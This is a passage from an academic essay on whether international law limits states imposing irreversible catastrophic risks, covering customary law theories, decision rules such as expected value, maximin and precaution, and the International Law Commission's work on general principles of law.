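On this test, the principle about irreversible risk fits existing law and practice only in part. States have banned biological weapons, and they often consult their neighbours about projects that could cause damage across a border. But nuclear deterrence exposes many countries to a danger they did not accept, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice could not conclude that the law forbids every use of nuclear weapons. The principle does much better on justification, because it helps both to prevent disasters and to include those affected. The obstacle is salience, because no code on self-spreading vaccines has been widely adopted. The neighbour can argue that the other government should help to create one, but it probably cannot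 claim that the principle is already law.

Dworkin expected the objection that powerful states would never accept his theory. He replied that they already defend their conduct in legal terms, so a better account of the law can expose their bad excuses. A harder problem is that states agree to many rules knowing that no court can enforce them. Interpreting those rules as though such a court existed credits states with commitments they might have refused.

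Fit also constrains judges least where the law has the largest gaps. If states have done almost nothing about a technology, nearly any decent principle is compatible with their record, so judges would have to choose on moral justification alone. The releasing government could then fairly say that the judges were applying their own philosophy.

### Moral judgement in customary law

Brian Lepard and John Tasioulas argue, without appealing to the imaginary court, that moral judgement is already part of identifying customary law. On the orthodox view, customary law requires both practice and acceptance as law.

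Lepard (2012), in *Fundamental Ethical Principles and Customary International Law*, argues that nobody can identify customary rules "in an ethical vacuum". He thinks a customary rule emerges when states generally believe that it is desirable to have a binding rule on some matter, now or in the near future. He treats state practice as evidence of this belief, not as a separate requirement. He takes his ethical principles from documents states have endorsed, such as the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration. The main one is "unity in diversity", the principle that states should seek cooperation while respecting their differences.

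This is a clever answer to a government that says it never accepted the standard, because Lepard can point to values it has publicly declared. But those values are very broad, and Lepard acknowledges that they can conflict, for instance when a state's control of its natural resources threatens the global environment.

Tasioulas (2015), in *Customary International Law*, separates state practice from acceptance, which he treats as a moral judgement that a rule ought to become law or that an existing customary rule is justified. This resolves an old puzzle about how new customs begin. If states had to believe that they were already following the law, every new customary rule would have to begin with a mistake. On Tasioulas's account, the first states to support a rule need only believe that it should be law.

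Anyone identifying a customary rule must then consider how well it fits what states do and accept, and how well it is morally justified. Strong acceptance and a strong moral case can compensate for sparse practice. Tasioulas thinks this is useful where states have had no opportunity to develop a practice, and gives the law of outer space as an example. States have also had no opportunity to develop a practice on many dangerous technologies.

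But Tasioulas thinks a principle always needs acceptance to become custom, however good it is. The neighbour would have to show, from votes and official statements, that governments widely believe there should be a legal rule against imposing irreversible risks. In 1996, the evidence showed that governments were deeply divided on nuclear weapons.

Lawyers disagree about whether courts reason this way. The main evidence is a 1986 case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, in which the International Court of Justice found customary bans on force and intervention. Many commentators believe the Court relied heavily on what states said and discounted much of what they did. *In Defence of Relative Normativity* (Tasioulas, 1996) defends the judgment using Dworkin's theory. The International Law Commission, a UN body that studies and codifies the law, denied in 2018 that the judgment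 allows any trade-off between the two elements.

Tasioulas (2020), in *Prosper Weil and the Mask of Classicism*, accuses the Commission of hiding a change in the law behind traditional language. The Commission allows the same official statement to count as evidence of both practice and acceptance, so its insistence on two separate elements means less than it seems. This criticism is convincing, but it shows only that the practice requirement has become loose, not that judges are using moral reasoning where practice is lacking, as his own account needs.

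### The positivist reply

Legal positivists hold that the content of the law depends on social facts, such as what states have enacted or accepted, and not on moral merit. Joseph Raz, one of the most influential positivists, based his version on the purpose of authority. He argued that people benefit from an authority when they do better by following its directives than by weighing the reasons themselves. For example, two approaching ships need a rule about which way to turn, and the rule would be useless if the captains had to settle what was fair before they could know what it was.

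The same would happen in the vaccine case. The governments already disagree about whether the release is morally acceptable. If they have to answer that question to find out what the law is, they cannot use the law to settle it.

Raz thought judges may have to use moral reasoning when legal sources do not settle a case, but that in doing so they make new law. In a real gap, a positivist and a follower of Dworkin might therefore recommend the same principle, but they would disagree about what the law was before the judgment. The follower of Dworkin might say the releasing government had been breaking the law all along, while the positivist would say it had not. This disagreement matters a great deal if the neighbour is claiming compensation.

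Positivists need not believe that consent makes law legitimate. Raz himself developed an alternative, the service conception, on which an authority is legitimate if it helps its subjects do what they already have reason to do. In *Custom, Jus Cogens, and Human Rights* (2015), Tasioulas uses this conception, rather than consent, to explain the legitimacy of international law.

The best available reason for applying a standard to a state that has not accepted it is probably that the state may do better by following a common safety rule than by trusting its own judgement. Every government has strong reason not to start a pandemic, but a government assessing its own project is likely to be biased. This argument supports only rules definite enough to follow, because a government that interprets a broad principle for itself is still relying on its own biased judgement.

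### Consent and graded legal force

The French lawyer Prosper Weil gave the best-known warning against letting values decide what counts as law. In *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?*, Weil (1983) examines the dangers of several newer doctrines, including jus cogens, the idea that some rules are so important that states may not depart from them even by treaty. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Prosper Weil*, Knop (2020) separates two of his worries. The first was that lawyers were blurring the line between law and other norms by giving some legal force to the acts of international organisations. The second was that they were ranking legal rules by importance and extending them more widely, which made it hard to tell who owed what to whom.

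Weil thought international law exists to help states with very different beliefs coexist and cooperate. He believed it could do this only if it rested on their consent and remained neutral between their ideologies. Otherwise the most powerful states, or the largest group of states, could present their own values as those of the international community, and he predicted that a "de facto oligarchy" would rule.

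A government could misuse a principle about irreversible risk against a rival. It could declare the rival's AI programme an irreversible risk to humanity and cite the principle as something close to law to justify sanctions or even an attack. The vaguer the principle's legal status, the harder it would be to refute the claim.

The legal scholar Richard Falk dismissed Weil's article as nostalgia for an earlier period of certainty, but Tasioulas answers it on its own terms. Because Weil defended consent for its results, he needed to show that the older law had secured coexistence and cooperation, that it had done so because it was based on consent, and that the world had not changed too much for this to continue. According to Tasioulas, Weil mostly assumed these things. The last assumption looks especially doubtful for technologies that could cause a catastrophe. Letting states opt out of rules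 is tolerable when the consequences fall mainly on themselves, but an engineered pandemic would spread to other states.

Weil's argument has a gap, but the value-based alternative may still be unsafe. Tasioulas himself fears that authoritarian governments could exploit this approach if lawyers adopt it without saying so and without a principled basis.

Weil's position also has a moral basis that its critics can easily overlook. *International ethics and international law* argues that the rule of law is an ethical idea that gives rules priority over outcomes. Someone who accepts this has a moral reason not to describe a good principle as law before it becomes law. The neighbour can respect that reason by presenting its principle openly as a moral demand and a proposal for a treaty.

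### Between apology and utopia

The Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi doubted that anyone could find a stable position between what states do and what they should do. In *From Apology to Utopia* (1989), he wrote that a legal argument must be both concrete, meaning tied to the behaviour and interests of states, and normative, meaning able to bind states whatever they want. An argument that follows state behaviour closely ends up excusing it, while one that departs from it starts to look like preaching. Lawyers who try to avoid one accusation expose themselves to the other, so they keep moving between the two kinds of argument.

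The principle about irreversible risk can be criticised whichever way it is justified. If its defenders base it on what governments accept, they will have to make an exception for nuclear deterrence and perhaps for any other risk that powerful states want to take. If they base it on moral argument, those states can object that it is only an opinion. An agreement about notice periods is more likely to face the first problem, and a principle reached by reflective equilibrium is more likely to face the second.

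Dworkin's test is meant to meet both demands by judging an interpretation of the law on how well it fits existing practice and how well it justifies that practice morally. Tasioulas uses the test to answer the charge that custom is indeterminate. But as a follower of Koskenniemi would point out, the test does not specify precisely how much fit is enough, or who decides when a moral advantage outweighs a poor match with practice.

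Another response focuses less on rules than on the people who apply them. The lawyer Jan Klabbers argues that, because law cannot guarantee right answers, officials need virtues that make them act responsibly. Feichtner (2016), in *Scholarship and Practice*, doubts that this helps in a world that offers little ethical guidance. She describes European debates in which lawyers set the ban on returning refugees to danger against state sovereignty, and political preference decided which prevailed. Honest, careful lawyers could presumably have reached either result.

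Koskenniemi's argument weakens the claim that a method of justification is neutral, but does less to weaken the claim that some answers are better supported than others. It also applies more to vague terms than to precise ones. A skilled lawyer can make "irreversible risk" mean many things, but would find it much harder to argue that two months' notice meets a six-month requirement.

### The "standard of civilisation"

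States outside Europe have historical reasons to distrust universal principles that others present to them. In the nineteenth century, European lawyers reserved full membership of the international legal community for states they considered civilised. Western powers used this standard to defend colonial rule and insist on their own courts for their citizens in China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire. Japan got rid of the foreign courts in 1899, after rebuilding its legal system along Western lines. The word "civilized" still appears in Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, and Dworkin complained that the consent theory could not explain which states qualify as civilized.

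B. S. Chimni, an Indian international lawyer, extends this criticism to custom as a whole. He argues that the doctrine took shape in imperial Europe, helped the colonial project and still protects the global capitalist system. Lepard agrees that older custom served Western powers, citing, for example, the doctrine of conquest, which the US Supreme Court invoked in 1823 to uphold the government's title to Native American land. But he argues that present-day custom often favours poorer countries, for instance by recognising each state's permanent sovereignty over its natural resources. He adds that societies outside Europe had developed their own customary law, including rules for their relations with one another.

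These replies show that custom need not serve the West, but they are less helpful on who decides what the shared ethical principles require. Lepard wants the process to include all states, weak and strong, but he would give more weight to the views of governments that take account of their people's views, through elections or otherwise. A good argument for this is that a dictator's opinion is poor evidence of what a population accepts. However, governments whose views count for less may see it as a new standard of civilisation.

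Chimni still wants international law to draw on ethics, in the form of a "juridical conscience of humankind", which Lepard finds too amorphous. The colonial record therefore counts more against principles that some states write for others than against moral principles in general. The principle about irreversible risk has an advantage here, because it condemns what colonial powers did when they tested nuclear weapons on other people's land. It would lose this advantage if a few rich countries decided on their own which risks were irreversible.

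### Whose idea of catastrophe

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) make a related criticism of the study of existential risk. They argue that its most influential approach, which they call techno-utopian, rests on three uncommon moral positions. The first is total utilitarianism, the view that people should aim for the greatest possible sum of well-being. The second is transhumanism, the view that transforming humans into more capable beings is valuable. The third is strong longtermism, the view that, at least in some situations, people should choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

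These positions affect what counts as a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who shaped the field, defined existential risk to include a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that, under this definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that kills everyone. They suspect few people would agree.

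Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the approach is unrepresentative is suggestive but thin. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, but the survey did not cover anyone outside philosophy. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. These respondents had joined the association, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people would accept some transhumanist ideas. They also accept that an unpopular view may be true, so their charge is less about whether a principle is sound than about whether a small group may base policy for everyone on it.

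A defender of the principle about irreversible risk can reply that it does not depend on any of these three positions, because almost any moral outlook contains a reason not to kill millions of people. But the word "irreversible" can reintroduce the disputed assumptions. Someone who accepts Bostrom's definition could argue that a lasting ban on advanced AI deprives future people of an enormous good without giving them a say. The principle would then count against the caution it seemed to support. Defining the harm by deaths and lasting injury rather than lost potential avoids this result and keeps the principle acceptable to more people.

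Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of catastrophes from the ethics of extinction, and using surveys and public deliberation to learn what people want from the distant future. Answers in the few surveys so far depend heavily on how researchers frame the questions, so deliberation, in which people can hear arguments and reconsider, seems the better method. If assemblies in many countries endorsed a limit on irreversible risks, a government could no longer dismiss it as the view of a few philosophers, though it could still refuse to accept it as law.

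## Ethical rules for small chances of catastrophe

Governments that agree not to impose irreversible risks on one another still have to decide how small a chance of disaster they may ignore. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for this, which can lead to opposite conclusions in the same case.

In a hypothetical case, a government must either permit or ban a technology that would save 1 million lives but has a probability p of killing 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive. If the government bans it, the million people die.

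### Expected value

The most common rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. The technology's expected death toll is p × 8 billion. If only lives count, and all count equally, the government should permit it only if that number is below 1 million, so p must be below 1 in 8,000.

The threshold makes intuitive sense if anyone might be among the million people saved. A person picked at random then has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being saved and a chance p of being killed, so the technology makes that person safer if p is below the threshold. But if the million all lived in one country, people elsewhere would bear the risk and gain nothing, and the threshold would be the same.

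The physicist Adrian Kent applied this method to a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Before it opened, some people feared that it could create a hypothetical kind of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of this over ten years was below 1 in 50 million, and called that limit "safe and stringent". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this limit by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd", but it is a standard method of risk analysis. Kent also stressed that 1 in 50 million was an upper limit, and that the true risk might well be zero.

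### When nobody knows the probability

If experts' estimates of p for the invented technology range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million, expected deaths range from 8 million to 8,000. Whether the government should ban the technology or permit it then depends on which experts it believes.

Real estimates can be at least this unreliable. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The physicists had argued from established physics that the reaction would not spread, but they gave no probability, and Kent found no way to derive one from their analysis. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton made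 the number up.

Extreme outcomes may be hard to estimate even with good data. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) gives the example of how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The UN's climate panel puts the chance of more than five degrees at about 5 per cent. Nobody knows whether the probabilities follow a bell curve or have a "fat tail", in which extremes are much more common. A bell curve would leave little chance of more than about six degrees, but a fat tail would put the chance of more than ten degrees above 1 per cent.

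Economists call a danger a risk if they can assign it a probability and an uncertainty if they cannot, a distinction Frank Knight made in 1921. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) adds an intermediate case, bounded uncertainty, where only a range of probabilities is known. Regulators can then find the breakeven point and check whether the whole range lies on one side of it. They cannot use this method to decide on the hypothetical technology, because the breakeven point of 1 in 8,000 falls inside the experts' range. If the highest estimate were 1 in 10,000, the technology would cause at most 800,000 expected deaths, and the government could permit it without settling which expert was right.

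The government could instead weight the estimates by how far it trusts them. If it trusts the highest and the lowest equally, the average is about 1 in 2,000, which means 4 million expected deaths, enough to justify a ban. It should still choose a ban if it gives the pessimists only a 13 per cent chance of being right and the optimists the rest. When experts disagree this widely, expected value can favour caution even if the pessimists are probably wrong, because nearly all the expected deaths come from the possibility that they are right.

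Sunstein would object that these weights have no basis. Phillips-Robins replies that policymakers cannot avoid them, since every decision is an implicit bet. A government that permits the technology on grounds of expected value is betting that p is below 1 in 8,000. Sunstein accepts that such bets can be inferred from behaviour, but notes that the same is true of his two Labradors. A government can reasonably act on its best guess when it has to choose, but it is much harder to see why another state should let that guess determine its own duties.

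### Maximin

Under the maximin rule, the government ignores probabilities, compares the worst outcome of each option, and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of a ban is 1 million deaths, and the worst outcome of permission is 8 billion, so maximin requires a ban. It would require a ban even if p were 1 in a trillion, when the expected death toll from the catastrophe would be less than 0.01.

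Economists have long objected that maximin amounts to infinite risk aversion. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives, but with a 0.001 per cent chance that trials have missed a serious danger to millions of patients. Under maximin, the drug would stay off the market. Sunstein thinks the objection fails under pure uncertainty, because nobody can say that the feared outcome is unlikely, but he accepts that it could succeed where the probabilities are known to be small. In the invented case, even the pessimists put p at only 1 in 1,000, so the objection has some force.

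Maximin can also fail to give an answer. Suppose the technology might prevent a pandemic that could also kill 8 billion people. Both options then have the same worst outcome, so maximin favors neither. Phillips-Robins considers this normal, since no policy removes every possibility of a deadly pandemic.

The rule's results also depend on what it is applied to. Baum and Wilson (2013), in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, consider a version that aims to make the worst-off person's life as good as possible. If some lives are worse than no life at all, that version could favour killing everyone, a conclusion they reject.

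A government can give the worst case extra weight without basing its whole decision on it. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends this approach, arguing that people may reasonably care more about worse scenarios even when they know the probabilities. If the government counted each death in the catastrophe ten times, for example, the threshold would move from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 80,000. But the extra weight needs its own justification, and a government that wanted the technology would presumably choose a low weight.

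### Precaution and its limits

Versions of the precautionary principle differ greatly in strength. The Rio Declaration, which states adopted in 1992, says that where serious or irreversible damage is threatened, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. In the Wingspread statement of 1998, a group of scientists, officials and activists went further, calling for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment and for the activity's proponents to bear the burden of proof.

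Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". A rule against every threat to health forbids both permitting the invented technology, which threatens 8 billion people, and banning it, which condemns 1 million. He thinks people overlook this because they notice the dangers of new technology more readily than the benefits they lose without it.

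A defender of strong precaution could reply that killing people is worse than failing to save them, and that the rule concerns only killing. Many people share that view, and it would break the tie. But a government also acts when it imposes a ban. If it stops a developer that is ready to save a million people, it is hard to argue that the government merely failed to save them.

The Rio wording avoids the paralysis because it rules out only one excuse for delay. A government could not defend the technology by pointing out that scientists disagree about p. However, the wording does not specify whether a ban is the right measure or what makes a measure cost-effective. Its legal status is also a separate question from its moral merit.

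The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to make precaution more definite by restricting it. His principle allows decision-makers to follow maximin only if they meet three conditions, which he took from John Rawls. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, lists them:

- They lack reliable information about probabilities.
- They care little for what they could gain beyond the minimum that precaution secures.
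- They face outcomes that are unacceptable.

He also requires the threat to be realistic. In his example, someone chooses between two offers without knowing the odds. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. The person should take the second offer, because the extra $50 is not worth risking a bullet.

The invented technology plainly involves an unacceptable outcome, and its probabilities are arguably unreliable. But Gardiner's principle does not justify a ban, because nobody should treat a million lives as a minor gain. If a safer method could save the same people at a higher price, the risky technology's only advantage would be saving money, and the principle would support a ban even though nobody knew p.

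Sunstein objected that the condition about gains limits the principle to trivial cases, since real precautions against threats such as climate change are expensive. Gardiner replied that a large sum can still be relatively unimportant. If people could rule out catastrophic climate change and guarantee everyone a decent life by waiting two more years for their luxuries, they might care little about the delay, whatever it cost in dollars. This seems right, but anyone applying the principle then has to judge which losses matter.

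Phillips-Robins makes a different objection, that nobody can decide whether a threat is realistic without estimating its probability. This is too strong, since the Los Alamos physicists dismissed the idea that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere because the proposed mechanism conflicted with established physics. But a mechanism that survives such scrutiny may still be very unlikely, so the test can rule out fanciful threats but cannot rank the remaining dangers. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster would reserve precaution for cases where cost-benefit analysis gives no answer, and *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule captures how people take care. A legal standard does not have to capture all of that, as long as it works well in the cases it covers.

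### Limits on each person's risk

A government could also limit the chance of death that an activity may impose on any person, however much others benefit. Kent cites guidelines from Britain's National Radiological Protection Board on the disposal of solid nuclear waste. In 2003, they required the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people to stay below 1 in 100,000 a year, and operators had to keep reducing it until it fell below 1 in 1 million.

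If the hypothetical technology is dangerous for only one year, each person's risk is p. A ceiling of 1 in 100,000 would forbid the technology on the pessimists' estimate and permit it on the optimists'. This ceiling is much stricter than an expected-value test. If p were 1 in 50,000, the technology would cause 160,000 expected deaths and save more than six times as many people, but the ceiling would still make it unlawful. That is a serious drawback, but the ceiling can be justified to people abroad who bear the risk and get nothing in return.

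However, a ceiling on individual risk does not account for how many people might die together. The waste guidelines protect a group of typically a few to a few hundred people. If the same ceiling applied to a danger to everyone, it would allow up to 80,000 expected deaths a year. Kent corrected for this by assuming that policy forbids a risk above 1 in 1 million a year of killing about five people. He then kept the expected number of deaths the same for a risk to the whole world population, which gave a limit of roughly 1 in 1,000 trillion a year (10⁻¹⁵).

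Hardly any evidence could show that a new technology meets such a limit. Kent conceded that his figure might be too strict because it leaves out benefits. But he did not accept that such caution would end progress. He thought that in the collider case, more theoretical work and a gradual start to the experiments could have greatly lowered the upper bound on the risk.

### Future generations

The calculations so far count only people alive today. Suppose that without the catastrophe 100 million people would be born each year for the next 8,000 years, 800 billion in all, or 100 times the present population. If their lives count equally, the total loss is 808 billion lives, and the expected value threshold falls from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 800,000. The optimists' estimate of 1 in 1 million still passes narrowly.

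The argument for counting future people equally is that when someone is born seems no better a reason for ignoring them than where they are born. Baum and Wilson ask how people would choose if they did not know which member of society they would be, and conclude that they would value everyone equally. Kent sees no good reason to favor an unknown person alive today over one born later. He also finds some support in the official radiation guidelines, which gave people at any future time at least as much protection as people alive now.

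Economists usually discount future costs and benefits, at rates that Gardiner puts at 2 to 10 per cent a year. At a rate r, a loss t years from now counts for 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of the same loss today. At 2 per cent, the 800 billion future lives count as about 5 billion, which moves the threshold back to roughly 1 in 13,000. At 5 per cent, one death today outweighs 39 billion deaths 500 years from now.

Gardiner points out that the usual reasons for discounting are ethical claims. One is that future people will be richer and can afford to pay more. This can justify discounting money, but it is a poor reason to discount deaths, and it does not apply if nobody survives. A better reason is that another disaster might wipe out humanity anyway, in which case a ban would protect fewer people than the calculation assumes. That supports a small discount based on the chance of other disasters, not a standard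 commercial rate.

It is harder to say whether people who never exist lose anything. Kent asks whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, if the planet remained fit for life. Anyone who thinks so must place a high value on future lives, since the immediate death tolls are nearly the same. People who disagree will not be persuaded by the lower threshold, but they can still accept duties to people who will in fact be born, such as not leaving them a contaminated environment or a virus that keeps returning.

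### When tiny probabilities take over

Counting future lives makes expected value very sensitive to remote possibilities. Kent estimated that if humanity lasted another billion years at about its present size, its end would cost 10¹⁷ lives. A technology that saves a million people would then have to be banned unless its chance of ending humanity were below 1 in 100 billion. Anyone who could describe a barely possible route to extinction could block almost any technology. Philosophers call the view that leads to such results fanaticism. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it as the view that, for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some more extreme disaster is even worse.

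Ignoring very small probabilities, the obvious response, has problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, and then keeps offering ten times as many years in exchange for a further 0.1 per cent cut in the probability. Each trade looks sensible. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for an unimaginably long life that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

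One has to accept the final ticket, refuse a trade that offers a vast improvement for a tiny extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas find none of these options comfortable. They also show that whether a risk falls below a probability cut-off depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A government that ignored every risk below 1 in 1 million could approve a thousand technologies, each just under that limit, and create a combined risk of nearly 1 in 1,000. A developer could also split one danger into many separate accidents, each too unlikely to count.

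Phillips-Robins offers a more practical answer: analysts should trust a claim less the more it promises or threatens, because extreme claims are more likely to contain errors than modest ones. If a calculation relies on a tiny chance of a huge loss, the agency should also have to explain in words why the danger is plausible. This prevents an official from banning a technology just by multiplying a guess by 10¹⁷, though it does not solve the paradox.

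### Which rules states and courts could apply

A government must be able to tell in advance whether it complies with a legal standard, and other governments must be able to check. Maximin is definite enough for this and would require little more than a list of possible outcomes, but no state would accept a rule that can forbid a useful drug because of a one-in-a-trillion danger.

A duty to assess a project's expected value and publish the assessment would work better than a rule about what that value must be. The evidence would include estimates of p from experts with no stake in the project, an estimate of the lives saved, and an account of how the catastrophe could happen. A court could check whether the government had left out the pessimists' figure. It would be poorly placed to decide whether that figure deserved a weight of 10 or 15 per cent, although that choice determines the outcome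 in the invented case.

A court could apply Gardiner's principle without knowing the probability p if the principle were restated as a rule that a state may not run a realistic risk of mass death when a safer method would secure nearly all of the same benefit. The parties would have to produce evidence of a scientifically credible mechanism for the harm and compare the alternatives, including their cost and delay. Courts often make such comparisons. But the rule does not help when there is no safer method, as in the original example.

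For those cases, a numerical ceiling is the most workable standard. Regulators already use ceilings, and applying one requires an upper limit on p, not a precise estimate. States could extend the same protection to people born later, which would require evidence of how long the danger lasts. They could not sensibly base the standard on the number of future lives, because moving from 800 billion to Kent's 10¹⁷ changes the threshold more than 100,000-fold. They would also need a lower ceiling for dangers that could kill many people at once. Ethical argument can show why it should be lower, but the figures range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 trillion, so states would have to negotiate the number. Kent recommended agreeing on such limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, when fewer people have a stake in the answer.

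Even an agreed ceiling on p would not settle who bears the burden of proof. With estimates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million, a developer could not show that p is below a ceiling of 1 in 100,000, and an objecting state could not show that it is above. If the developer bears the burden, the technology stays banned and the million people die, whereas the technology goes ahead if the objecting state bears it.

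## General principles of law and equity

A state that wants others to accept a limit on catastrophic risk would normally have to negotiate a treaty with them or wait for custom to form. General principles of law offer a more direct route. Article 38 lists them as a separate source, so judges may apply one even if no treaty contains it and states have never followed it in their dealings with one another. A moral idea that qualifies as a general principle therefore binds states as law, including those that were not consulted.

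### The 1920 debate

In the summer of 1920, ten jurists met in The Hague to draft a statute for the Permanent Court of International Justice, and argued about what judges should apply when no treaty or custom settled a case. Their president, the Belgian Baron Descamps, proposed that judges apply rules recognised by "the legal conscience of civilised nations". He thought that a judge who dismissed a claim because no rule covered it (a non liquet) would be denying justice. He believed judges would not have to invent anything, because the basic law of right and wrong was engraved on every human heart.

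Elihu Root, a former American secretary of state, replied that governments might submit to a court that applied rules they all recognised, but not to one that applied principles that countries understood differently. This worry was also practical, since the committee hoped to give the court compulsory jurisdiction and would need governments to agree. The Italian member, Arturo Ricci-Busatti, thought no gap could arise, because it was a general principle of law that whatever is not forbidden is allowed. Bernard Loder of the Netherlands, who would dissent in the Lotus case seven years later, wanted the court to help widely respected principles develop into positive rules.

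Root and the English judge Lord Phillimore then drafted the compromise that became Article 38's "general principles of law recognized by civilized nations". According to the minutes quoted in *End of a Quinquennium of the ILC*, Phillimore explained that he meant principles that all nations accepted "in foro domestico" (in their own courts), such as good faith, certain rules of procedure, and res judicata, the rule that a final judgment settles the matter between the parties.

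Under Phillimore's reading, a judge looks for principles in statutes and court decisions, whereas Descamps wanted the judge to consult the conscience of nations. Moral principles can still apply under Phillimore's reading, but only after national legislators and courts have adopted them. Descamps accepted the new wording, however, and it does not expressly rule out his view. Lawyers have disagreed ever since about whose view the wording adopted.

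### Identifying a principle in national law

The International Law Commission took up the problem in 2018. The Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) records that members adopted twelve conclusions on second reading on 27 April 2026 and finished the commentaries to them on 27 July. The conclusions do not bind states, though courts often rely on the Commission's work.

The International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025) makes recognition by "the community of nations" a condition for any general principle. This wording comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and replaces the phrase "civilized nations". Oyarzábal (2025), speaking as chair of the drafting committee, explained in *General principles of law* that recognition comes mainly from states, although international organisations may contribute. The positions of campaign groups can provide context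 but do not count as recognition. Even if every virologists' association in the world endorsed a limit on dangerous experiments, the limit would not be a general principle until states or international organisations took it up.

A principle taken from national law qualifies as a general principle of law if countries recognise it in their own legal systems and someone then shows that it also belongs at the international level. States need not recognise it as a principle of international law. A parliament can therefore help to create an international obligation by passing a law meant only for its own country's factories.

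Showing this takes two steps. The first is to compare national laws and court decisions. The comparison must be "wide and representative" and include the different regions of the world, so a principle, whatever its merits, would fail if it were found only in England, France and Germany.

The second step, which the Commission calls transposition, is to determine whether the shared principle is compatible with the international legal system. Res judicata is easy to transpose because international courts also give final judgments. The principle that an injured person may take the wrongdoer to court is harder to transpose, because an international court can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. According to Oyarzábal, states do not have to formally adopt a principle, but it must be able to serve a regulatory function among them. Transposition therefore depends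 less on consent than one might expect.

### Principles formed within international law

The Commission also accepted general principles that have no source in national law. Lawyers must show that the community of nations has recognised such a principle as "intrinsic to the international legal system". Weinem (2026), in *Can International Law Form Its Own General Principles?*, explains that the principle must appear in various sources of international law and reflect and regulate the system's basic features. The sovereign equality of states is a standard example, which the Commission's special rapporteur on the topic, Marcelo Vázquez-Bermúdez, included in his 2025 report.

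Phillimore's examples give this category little support, and several governments resisted it. In the International Law Commission's debate of May 2025, a member reported that Indonesia, Singapore and the United States were concerned that the term "intrinsic" was too vague. Brazil and the United States suggested leaving the question open, and another speaker proposed wording under which the conclusions would cover principles from national law "without prejudice to" any that might form internationally. Some members also worried about state consent. The drafting committee agreed that these principles do not have to pass the two-part test for custom, so a lawyer who lacks the state practice to prove a custom might call the rule a general principle instead.

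The Commission kept the category but narrowed it. The committee deleted a paragraph from the earlier draft that allowed for other general principles formed within the international system. Bjorge objects in *General principles of law formed within the international legal system* that the test for these principles is more restrictive than the test for principles from national law, which is the opposite of the governments' complaint. Weinem finds the Commission's approach convincing.

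The narrow test is a serious obstacle for ethical principles. States have dealt with one another for centuries without a rule against imposing irreversible risks, so it is hard to call such a rule a basic feature of their system. The best candidate is probably Judge Shahabuddeen's 1996 argument that no state's sovereignty can include a right to wipe out all the others. One could defend that principle as an implication of sovereign equality, and Oyarzábal expected the commentary to explain how deduction helps identify principles of this kind. But nuclear-armed states would deny having recognised the principle, and it covers only the most extreme disasters.

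### What general principles are for

Conclusion 10, on the functions of general principles of law, begins by stating that they "may contribute to the coherence of the international legal system". It adds that they can give rise to substantive rights and duties and to rules of procedure and responsibility, and that they help "to interpret and complement other rules of international law". Its final paragraph states that they are "mainly resorted to" when other rules "do not address or resolve a particular issue in whole or in part".

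Gap-filling lost prominence during the drafting. According to the International Law Commission's guide to its work, the special rapporteur proposed a separate conclusion on gap-filling in 2022. The 2023 draft still listed it first in the conclusion on functions. In 2025 the committee moved it to the end, and Oyarzábal described it as a statement of fact about when lawyers mostly turn to general principles. The committee wanted to make clear that general principles are a source of law in their own right and can create duties.

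The word "may" in the opening sentence was also added late. Members pointed out that principles taken from national law can also cause tension within international law, so the Commission could not promise coherence.

The phrase "address or resolve" matters most where the law has gaps. The committee chose it to cover both a missing rule and a rule that provides only part of a solution. It does not help critics of a clear rule, who must either show that the rule conflicts with an established general principle or argue for reform.

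Courts have used general principles much more narrowly than the International Law Commission's tenth conclusion would allow. The UAE Mission to the UN, which regards these principles as supplementary, told other governments that the International Court of Justice has very rarely referred to them, and then primarily for procedural rules. A judge could cite the tenth conclusion to derive a new duty about a dangerous technology, but would find few precedents for doing so.

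### Strict liability as a test case

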